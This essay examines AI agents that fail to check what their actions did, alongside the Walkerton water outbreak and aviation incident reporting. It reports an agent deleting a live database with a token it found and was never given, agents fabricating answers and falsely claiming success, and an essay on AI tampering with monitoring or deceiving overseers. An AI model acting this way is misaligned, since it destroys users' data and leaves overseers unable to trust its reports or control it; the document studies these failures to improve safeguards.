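Unlike an airliner, a driverless car can often stop when something goes wrong. But it has to detect the problem by itself, and Cruise's taxi failed to do that when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

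## AI agents that do not check what their actions did

Unlike a robotaxi, an AI agent that works on a computer can nearly always stop, and it can usually find out what its last action did by running one more command. But agents often do neither. They carry on as though a failed step had worked, or tell the user that a job is done when it isn't.

### What an agent gets back

Such an AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model reads a text containing its instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. It then writes a tool call, such as a command to create a folder. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or calls a tool that signals it is done.

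The result of a command is normally text: the command's output, any error message, and an exit code, which is 0 if the command reported no problem. The agent can't observe anything else, so it can learn that a folder is missing only if a result mentions it, and most results leave some question about what happened unanswered.

| Result | What the agent learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
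| "permission denied" | the system refused the command | whether there is another way to do the job |
| no message, exit code 0 | the command ran without reporting an error | whether the right thing changed |
| 50 rows of data | these rows exist | whether there are more |
| no answer within 30 seconds | the reply is late or lost | whether the command took effect |

The model's own sentences also stay in the text, so once it has written that the folder exists, that statement is part of its input at every later step, alongside the tool results. Its internal model can therefore differ from the actual state even if no tool returns anything false.

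### A folder that did not exist

On 21 July 2025, Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports that Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.

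The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and began moving files. According to Gupta's analysis, Windows responds to a move into a non-existent folder by renaming the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before. With three files, it would go like this:

| Command | What the agent took the state to be | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
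| create folder "new" | an empty folder called "new" | no such folder |
| move file A to "new" | the folder holds A | A is now a file called "new" |
| move file B to "new" | the folder holds A and B | B is now the file called "new", and A is gone |
| move file C to "new" | the folder holds A, B and C | C is now the file called "new", and A and B are gone |

The first move only renamed a file, so it did no lasting damage. If the agent had looked for the folder at any time before the second move, Gupta would have lost nothing. Instead, Gupta noticed that the folder was missing and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent then tried to recover the files from a place that had never existed.

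The exact mechanism is less certain than the loss. A Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage quotes Gupta as knowing almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and having used AI to help write the technical explanation. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* also presents the story as Gupta's report. But other users have had similar losses. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an agent that wrote a renaming script for one command language and ran it in another, causing files to overwrite one another.

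### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking management software to car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor. It was doing routine work in staging, a separate version of the system for testing, when it encountered mismatched login credentials.

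Without asking, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the cloud company Railway. It searched for a token, a string of characters that authorises commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent then sent a single command, which deleted the volume holding the live data. This took nine seconds.

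The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers use payment records, calendars and emails to rebuild the bookings made since then. Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and the recovery took two days.

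For much of that time, the people involved were also wrong about the state of the data. Crane believed the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway also keeps copies for disaster recovery at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

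When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume. A language model generates such an explanation from the conversation so far, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though it does identify the missing check.

Checking the result afterwards would not have helped the PocketOS agent, because the command did what it was supposed to do. The agent needed feedback before its only harmful action, unlike Gemini CLI, which needed feedback between its actions.

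### Breaking the tools on purpose

These incidents don't show how often agents miss a fault. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases, fetching web data and running commands. In each test run, they made one tool fail in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the answer, so an agent that noticed the fault might get round it.

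The researchers compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones. They counted a run as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable, and as a fabrication if it presented a wrong or unsupported result as fact. Of 2,100 runs with a fault, 45.6 percent ended in a correct answer, 37.1 percent in an honest failure and 17.3 percent in a fabrication.

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
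|---|---|---|---|
| data came back truncated | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| data came back garbled | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| system refused access to a file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Truncated data causes the most fabrication because it looks like a normal result. In one case an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3 percent fabrication rate probably understates the danger, because truncation changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row.

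Agents that kept retrying a visibly failing command were less likely to invent an answer. Those that retried it three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried it once or not at all. When data came back truncated or garbled, agents nearly always accepted it and moved on, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. An agent that has no expectation of how many rows a table should contain gets no prediction error when half of them are missing.

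To test whether the content of the reply caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs when the reply contained partial data and in 16.0 percent when it was a plain refusal. This comparison is better evidence than the table above because the tasks and tools were the same in both conditions.

Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault accounts for 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8 percent. They conclude that the fault matters more, though neither explains much. Rates still differed widely between models, with DeepSeek-V4 fabricating in 5.5 percent of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 got almost as many tasks right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. On truncated data, even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2 percent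 of runs.

The researchers then tried several changes:

| Change | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, truncated data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| agent acts without written reasoning | 25.6% | 52% |
| instruction never to invent data | 13.7% | 40% |
| monitor, final check by code only | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| full monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The monitor combined a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. After an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool's output and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had received. The model then checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If either check found a problem, the agent could revise its answer once. In an earlier version, a model judged only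 whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The full monitor also raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, but it did little about truncation. It acted only after a visible error, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. The code couldn't catch the $32,000 total either, because that was the right sum for the rows the agent had. The instruction not to invent data also failed, because the agent had no sign that anything was missing.

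The agents normally could not change the permissions on a locked file. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4 went from solving 9.7 percent of those tasks to 81.9 percent. The PocketOS agent was also getting around an access problem when it looked for a token. Such persistence makes an agent more useful, but it also means that being denied access may not stop it.

### What the supervisor sees

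A person or program supervising an agent often knows the state of the system only from the agent's account. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often that account is a false success, in which the agent reports that it finished a task but the system's state shows it did not. The main data came from tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. A program checks whether the agent did the job by comparing the final state with the correct one, regardless of what the agent wrote. In one false success, an airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

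| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversations | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| failures | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| false success, as a share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| false success, as a share of all conversations | 9.8% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tests, about one conversation in ten ended with a customer wrongly believing that the agent had done what they asked. Advani found these cases by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully". A manual check of 200 failures matched 91.5 percent of the labels.

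In the telecom test, unlike the other two, the simulated customer can operate the phone and see whether it works. This independent check may have prevented false successes, but Advani calls that a hypothesis because there was only one such test and it produced only 15 false successes. The telecom test also differs in its tasks, tools and rules. Some of its tasks are supposed to end with a transfer to a human, and Advani's method counts a message about a transfer as honest. This could lower the false-success figure even if the customer's ability to check made no difference. A proper experiment would give agents the same tasks twice and let the customer see whether the agent's actions worked in only one of the runs.

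A single case hints that the customer does matter. One version of the telecom test has no simulated customer, and the agent calls a "done" tool when it considers the task finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a GPT model that measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second when the task required at least 200, and then called "done". So agents can stop too early on telecom tasks as well, though one example can't show how often.

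Companies often use a second AI model to judge an agent's work. Advani gave five judges a mixture of real and false successes and measured each judge's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best judge scored 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

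Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. When Advani asked them to compare false successes with honest failures, they usually rated the honest failures as worse, although the agent had failed in both. A company that used such a judge to train its agents would reward them for falsely claiming success.

A simple statistical program that looked for telltale words did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. If staff could review only a tenth of all conversations, this program would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge, but half the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. Its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, and rewriting honest messages in a confident style made it misclassify 20 to 25 percent of them. The judges, which included GPT-4o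 and o3-mini, were also older than many of the agents they assessed, and current models may do better.

Advani found a similar pattern in coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving email, shopping and other apps. In failed runs where the agent recorded either success or failure, it recorded success 75.8 percent of the time. Many of these agents had only looked up information and never made the change the user wanted.

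The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents that wrote out their reasoning fabricated less. But in Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest rate of false success, at 79 percent of failures. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 13 percent. Qwen3-Max-Thinking generated reasons why the action should have worked, but didn't check the state to see whether it had.

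### Reporting failure and progress

An agent may also report success after receiving an error from a tool. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this behavior in isolation in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed and the error was clearly visible, then asked for a reply to the user. For example, a model might be asked to summarize an attachment after an error showed that it was missing.

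| Instructions to the model | False success | Invented details | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| also disclose what failed and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| fill in a form: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The form worked for every model. Claude Sonnet 5's false success rate, for example, fell from 34 percent to zero. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so they can't say which of these helped. All the tasks involved a failure, so the experiment also can't show whether the form makes agents too cautious when a tool has worked.

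Four-fifths of the requests put pressure on the model, so the 22.8 percent figure is not a rate for everyday use. In the first three models tested, nearly all the false successes came from requests in which the user either insisted on a definite choice or asked the model to conceal the failure. When the user insisted on a choice, 85 percent of replies under the basic instructions were false successes, compared with hardly any of the replies to neutral requests. Zhu and colleagues used one set of human ratings and did not measure whether a second rater would agree.

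Many agent programs use the agent's progress reports to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu required agents in the telecom test to end each message with a tag for the stage of the task, and compared the tags with the actual state. Tags from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90 percent of the time before the agents had changed anything and about 88 percent of the time once the task was complete. In between, they were right only 6 to 12 percent of the time. Most of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed.

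Newer models tended instead to report finished work as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48 percent of the time at the end. These figures ignore the format of its replies, which broke the rules of the test. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern. This mistake is usually the safer one because it leads to an unnecessary check. It can still do harm if the agent repeats a completed step, such as a payment.

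An agent can also report the same state differently when its circumstances change. In a second set of tests with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. The agents may have been reporting that their own part was over, but a program that reads "completed" would stop the whole task. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check such reports against the state wherever they can.

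None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

| Study | Agents tested | Compared with current models |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | older or smaller than the leading models |
| Advani, customer service | eight, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | leading models of about a year ago |
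| Advani, AppWorld | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3, DeepSeekCoder | several generations old |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron Super 3 and three small models | the best are about a generation behind |
| Wang and colleagues | twelve in the telecom test, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | the newest are slightly behind |

The exact percentages will therefore be out of date for the best models. Misreporting has not gone away, though. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models tested, was still wrong about half the time once a task was complete. Many companies also run smaller, cheaper models, and the older figures may still apply to those.

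### Look, act, read back, report

Suppose a user asks an agent to move 40 invoices into a new folder and delete the old one. At each step, a careful agent states what it expects to find, checks what is there, and stops if the two differ.

| Step | Expected state | If the state is different |
|---|---|---|
| list the old folder | 40 invoices and nothing else | ask the user about the other files |
| create the new folder and list it | an empty folder | stop, with every file still in place |
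| copy one invoice and compare it with the original | two identical files | stop and report the fault |
| copy the rest, count them and compare them | 40 identical pairs | keep the originals and list what is missing |
| check the old folder again, then delete it | nothing has changed since the first listing | copy or ask about any new files before deleting |
| list both locations | 40 invoices in the new folder, no old folder | report exactly what is there |

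Gemini CLI would have stopped at the second step. Copying is also safer than moving, because the originals remain until the agent has compared the copies with them.

Before a destructive step, an agent has to establish what the command will affect. At PocketOS, the agent should have looked up which services used the volume and whether the live system was one of them. If it couldn't find out, it should have asked. It should also have looked for a backup outside the volume. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* points out that a backup is unverified until somebody has restored it, so finding a backup file isn't enough. The agent should check immediately before it acts, because somebody may change the state after an earlier check.

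Reading back after writing means querying the state itself, not rereading the reply to the command. It works best by a separate route, such as listing a folder to confirm that a command created it. An agent can check incoming data in the same way. Before adding up a sales table, it can query the database for the table's row count. If the count is 80 and the agent has 40 rows, its data is incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues did not test this check, but it provides an expectation to compare the data against, which their agents lacked.

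An agent can check the result of an action before the result is visible. If a payment request times out, the money may have gone through even though the account doesn't show it yet. An agent that pays again makes the same mistake as the beer-game players who forgot what they had already ordered. It should wait and check again, or give both requests the same reference number so that the bank can recognise the second as a duplicate.

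An agent should base its final report on a fresh check of the state, because its earlier messages may describe things that never happened. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool describes an agent that reported a set of new files as finished and tested, though none of them existed on disk. Zhu and colleagues' form has a field for evidence, but an agent could fill that in from memory too. It is safer if the software around the agent runs the final file listing or test and pastes in the result. The invoice report might then read: "The new folder contains 40 invoices, all identical to the originals. The old folder has been deleted. I did not check whether any program still uses the old location."

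These checks take time. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run on top of the agent's 11 steps. Simple listings and counts take much less time, and an agent can save the most thorough checks for actions it can't undo.

Telling an agent to follow this procedure doesn't guarantee that it will. The PocketOS agent's rules already included warnings against guessing and running irreversible commands that nobody had requested. Crane wants the safeguards built into the systems that agents use, with tokens that permit only certain actions and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. Many tools already have settings that make the agent ask the user for permission. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code has such settings, but that some programmers prefer to let the agent make more decisions itself, partly to save time.

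According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), volumes that an agent deletes through the company's programming interface now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as they already did when a person deleted them from the dashboard. This gives people time to notice and undo a mistaken deletion like the one that took nine seconds. But they need an accurate report to notice the mistake, and an agent that deletes the wrong volume may tell them that everything went well.

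## Feedback to companies and regulators

When an AI agent deletes the wrong volume, its user needs to know, and so do the agent's developer, the cloud company and perhaps a regulator, because they decide what the next agent will be able to do. They can learn from the accident only if somebody tells them. Organisations are agents too, and a regulator's sensors are inspections, test results and complaints. Its internal model is what its officials believe about the industry. It acts through permits, orders and fines, often after a delay of years.

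### Layers of control

Leveson arranges organisations in a hierarchy of controllers. A legislature passes laws, a regulator turns them into standards, a company's managers turn the standards into procedures, and the staff operate the process. Each level sets constraints on the one below and needs reports from it to know whether the constraints are being met. An organisation's orders can therefore go wrong in the same four ways as a furnace controller's commands, for example by coming too late. Leveson would rather have managers take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in if they can't or won't.

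The upper levels seldom observe the process directly. A minister learns about tap water quality from officials' summaries, which are based on the water utility's records. This puts the minister in much the same position as someone supervising an AI agent through the agent's own messages. If the staff at the bottom record something false, everyone above will believe it unless they also get a report by a different route.

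### Seven deaths in Walkerton

In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into the drinking water of Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill, including 27 who developed a complication that can destroy the kidneys. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) sets out the findings of a public inquiry that heard 114 witnesses.

One of the town's three wells, Well 5, was shallow and drew its water from cracked rock, so surface water could reach it quickly. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 mm of rain fell and carried bacteria into the well from manure on a nearby farm. The farm's owner had spread the manure according to accepted practice.

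The utility added chlorine to the water to kill bacteria. Ontario's guidelines called for 0.5 milligrams per litre to be left after 15 minutes. This residual protects the water on its way through the pipes and also provides feedback, because a residual of zero means that contamination has used up the chlorine. But the operators usually added too little chlorine. For more than 20 years they had also skipped most of the daily measurements and written made-up figures in the log. On 13 May the foreman, Frank Koebel, checked Well 5 without measuring the residual. O'Connor concluded that a measurement would almost certainly have shown no residual.

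| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 12 May | bacteria start entering the water through Well 5 |
| 15 May | the utility takes water samples and, that afternoon, turns off Well 5 |
| 17 May | a private laboratory tells the general manager, Stan Koebel, that samples contain *E. coli* |
| 18 May | two children are in hospital and many others miss school |
| 19 May | the local health unit asks Stan Koebel about the water, and he says it is "okay" |
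| 21 May | the health unit tells residents to boil their water |
| 23 May | the health unit learns of the laboratory's results |

Stan Koebel, Frank's brother, misled the health unit to hide that he had run Well 7 for days without a chlorinator. Well 7 did not contribute to the outbreak. He didn't know that *E. coli* could kill, and spent the weekend flushing the pipes with extra chlorine.

Every level above the Koebels also had a false model of the water supply.

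| Level | What it believed | What it had not checked or received |
|---|---|---|
| operators | even the untreated water was safe, and they often drank it | the daily chlorine residual |
| utility's commissioners | the manager would fix the faults that inspectors found in 1998 | any evidence that he had |
| health unit | the illness probably came from food | the laboratory's results |
| environment ministry | Well 5 was secure from surface water | its own files on the well, and the operators' logs |
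| provincial cabinet | the risks of cutting the ministry's budget were manageable | an assessment of those risks |

The health unit had reasons for its belief. This kind of *E. coli* usually spreads through food, people outside Walkerton were also falling ill, and the waterworks manager had given his assurance four times in two days. A needless warning would have made people less likely to believe the next one. O'Connor did not fault the health unit for waiting.

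### The reporting channel that disappeared

Until 1996, government laboratories tested most towns' water. A provincial guideline directed any laboratory that found unsafe water to tell the environment ministry's local office, which would then tell the local medical officer of health. That year, as part of budget cuts, the government closed some of its laboratories and ended routine testing for towns at the rest. Officials had planned to phase in the change over two to three years, but the government shortened this to two months. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation* describes what happened to the reports.

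Private laboratories took over the tests, and the guideline did not bind them. Some knew about the guideline but considered the results confidential, so they reported them only to their clients. The law required laboratories that tested blood to report certain diseases within 24 hours, but laboratories that tested drinking water had no such duty.

Officials noticed the problem several times. In a 1995 survey of 42 health units, 21 replied, and only six of those were receiving bad results in the way the guideline specified. In January 1997 a ministry supervisor, John Tooley, wrote that the number of bad results reaching the ministry had "dropped dramatically" since its own laboratories stopped testing. Someone who looked only at that number might have concluded that Ontario's water was improving. Two months later, the ministry office responsible for Walkerton checked four private laboratories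 and found that two were not reporting bad results, but it did nothing about this. That August the health minister asked the environment minister for either a change in the law or an assurance that health officers would be told of bad results. The environment minister replied that the guideline was enough. A ministry lawyer had already doubted that the government, which wanted fewer regulations, would consider a new one.

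Walkerton's first private laboratory voluntarily followed the guideline on notifying the ministry of unsafe results. It stopped doing this kind of testing in April 2000, and the town switched to a laboratory that had never heard of the guideline. The ministry therefore lost this source of warnings only weeks before the outbreak. Ontario made notification compulsory that August.

The Walkerton Inquiry estimated that a report from the laboratory on 17 May would have led to a warning by 19 May and spared 300 to 400 people from illness. The warning would probably not have saved any of the seven who died, because people were mainly exposed between 13 and 16 May, before the laboratory had any results to report.

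Only a sensor at the well could have detected the contamination in time. O'Connor found that a continuous chlorine monitor would have prevented the outbreak by sounding an alarm and probably shutting off the well. Ontario had called for such monitors at wells like this since 1994, but the ministry never went back to check the wells it had approved earlier. A ministry that can't react to bacteria within minutes can still make sure that wells have a device that does.

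### How pilots report their mistakes

Stan Koebel hid what he knew because he was afraid of getting into trouble. Aviation regulators have tried to remove that fear since the 1970s.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to pilots at other airlines.

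The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying for a reporting system and asking NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The system opened in 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what went wrong.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report on to the authorities with the name attached.
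3. Otherwise NASA returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. Analysts look for hazards and alert whoever can fix them.

The receipt is valuable to a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. Koebel would not have qualified, since he knew he was breaking the rules.

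NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

### Does protection work?

Protection affects how many people report. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports, and by the next year it was receiving half as many as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). In 2001 parliament made the reports confidential and barred the authorities from using them to prosecute the people who filed them. Flight safety reports then rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The 2001 law also made it illegal not to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

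In 2000, Dutch police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident at Schiphol, and Flight International reported that controllers then filed half as many incident reports. Dekker and Laursen write that reports elsewhere also fell sharply or even stopped when courts threatened to expose the people who wrote them.

It is much harder to show that more reports mean fewer accidents. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System says its reports contributed to several safety measures, including a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical moments, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. In Denmark, reports showed that private pilots kept straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority ran a campaign about it in late 2002. Christensen's figures show 52 such incidents in 2003 and 9 in 2006. But there was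 no comparison group, and the 2002 figure was only 23, so 2003 may have been a bad year.

The best evidence comes from *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), which analysed data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. A report can therefore prevent an accident only if somebody recognises what nearly happened. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 might have seemed only to have made an untidy approach.

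### What a count of reports can't tell a regulator

In some cases, voluntary reports have been a biased sample of what goes wrong, or officials have manipulated or ignored them.

*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 reports by European airline pilots, found that the number of reports depended on the type of error. Incidents caused by poor decisions offered especially few opportunities to learn. An airline that assumed its reports were representative could therefore train its pilots for the wrong problems.

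Even the direction of a trend in reports can mislead. In 2025, monthly reports to a safety programme for American charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer or that people may have reported less. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, so a fall of 30 percent could mean 30 percent fewer incidents, or the same number of incidents with the share reported falling from 50 to 35 percent.

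After the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers following a strike in 1981, the FAA repeatedly cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was still as safe as before. Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety* that a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the agency's database. Near-collision reports had actually been rising since the strike. The FAA raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

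But the rise in reports didn't prove that flying had become more dangerous, because pilots decided for themselves what counted as a near collision, and air traffic was growing. In 1985, when pilots filed 758 reports, the United States had its second-lowest number of mid-air collisions in 20 years. Moore notes that safety specialists generally considered such reports a poor measure of risk, whether they were rising or falling.

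A single truthful report is enough to show that a hazard exists, however biased the sample it came from, so the objection applies only to using reports to estimate how common the hazard is. For that, a regulator needs data that don't depend on anybody's willingness to report, such as data from flight recorders or random inspections.

Officials who ignore reports will probably also receive fewer of them in the future. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) points out that voluntary reporting works only if people believe that somebody will respond.

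### What overseers of AI can see

Sourbut (2026), in an essay named after Leveson's book, applies this hierarchy to AI. The lowest level is an AI agent and its user. The next is the teams that develop and monitor the agent, followed by the company's leaders and then society, which includes regulators, courts, insurers and the public. Sourbut, who did this kind of risk modelling at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks how each level senses, understands, decides and acts.

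A company that deploys agents learns what they do mainly through logs. It won't know what an agent is doing if someone falsifies the logs, or if the agent copies itself to a computer the company doesn't monitor. A regulator may receive good information but have too few experts to interpret it, or lobbyists may influence its conclusions. The public may know about a danger but lack the economic or political power to do anything about it.

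Sourbut argues that an AI system can interfere with any of the levels meant to control it. Unlike bacteria, which can't alter a chlorine log, a capable AI agent could tamper with its monitoring. AI systems could also produce propaganda, lobby legislators or deceive the people who check them. Each success would weaken the feedback that might have exposed the next one, so Sourbut expects control to be lost through a vicious circle rather than in a single moment.

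Automating research could remove feedback without any deception, because fewer human employees means fewer potential whistleblowers. At Walkerton, Robert McKay, a utility employee, anonymously called the ministry's emergency line to report that water samples had failed their tests. His call didn't end the false assurances, because the ministry's staff checked with Stan Koebel, who misled them. But a company that uses AI agents for most of its work might have nobody to make such a call.

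The essay identifies ways that control could fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are. However, customer-service agents that falsely reported success already show a milder form of the problem. Sourbut also sees ways for AI to strengthen oversight, for example by tracing which system took an action or by helping slow-moving governments anticipate new risks.

### Slow rules and new duties

Governments are slow to regulate. Leveson warns that safety standards can take years to develop or change, so they may fall behind current technology. In Ontario, almost five years passed between the survey that exposed the reporting problem and the regulation that fixed it. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

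Since August 2025, EU rules have required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, which avoids the problem Denmark had in 1997. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour limit, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

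Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

These duties mostly begin once somebody has been badly hurt, whereas aviation's reporting systems collect mistakes that did no harm. The deletion of PocketOS's database injured nobody, so California's law would not have required a report. The law makes one exception relevant to Sourbut's worry. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, even if no one is hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

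A company still has to notice such an event and decide that it qualifies. If California receives no reports in a year, its officials won't know whether any events went unnoticed. They could learn more by examining a random sample of companies' logs, much as the consumer group did with the FAA's original reports.

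## Harm that feedback cannot prevent or makes worse

The remedies so far, from a second sensor to a confidential reporting scheme, all give an agent better or earlier feedback. One objection is that feedback also makes an agent more powerful, and therefore more dangerous if it pursues the wrong goal. Another is that some harm becomes visible only when it is too late to undo.

### An agent that improves itself

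In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley argues that closed-loop AI, which can change its behaviour in response to its own results, is more likely to threaten humanity's survival than open-loop AI, which can't. For example, a machine that makes paperclips to a fixed plan will make as many tomorrow as it does today, but one that can count its output and change its own settings can find ways to make more. An open-loop AI gets better only when a person improves it, which gives that person a chance to decide whether it should. Worley compares closed-loop AI to a nuclear arsenal that launches automatically, and open-loop AI to one that needs a human decision to launch.

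Worley would therefore put a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, and especially on AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses that this would make people about 20 percent safer, without giving a calculation, and concedes five problems:

- No real system is completely open-loop, because its outputs can always affect its inputs somehow.
- Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when somebody connects them.
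- A system can be open-loop in one respect and closed-loop in another. A language model that has finished training can still change its behaviour by reading its own notes.
- A closed-loop AI could pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it.
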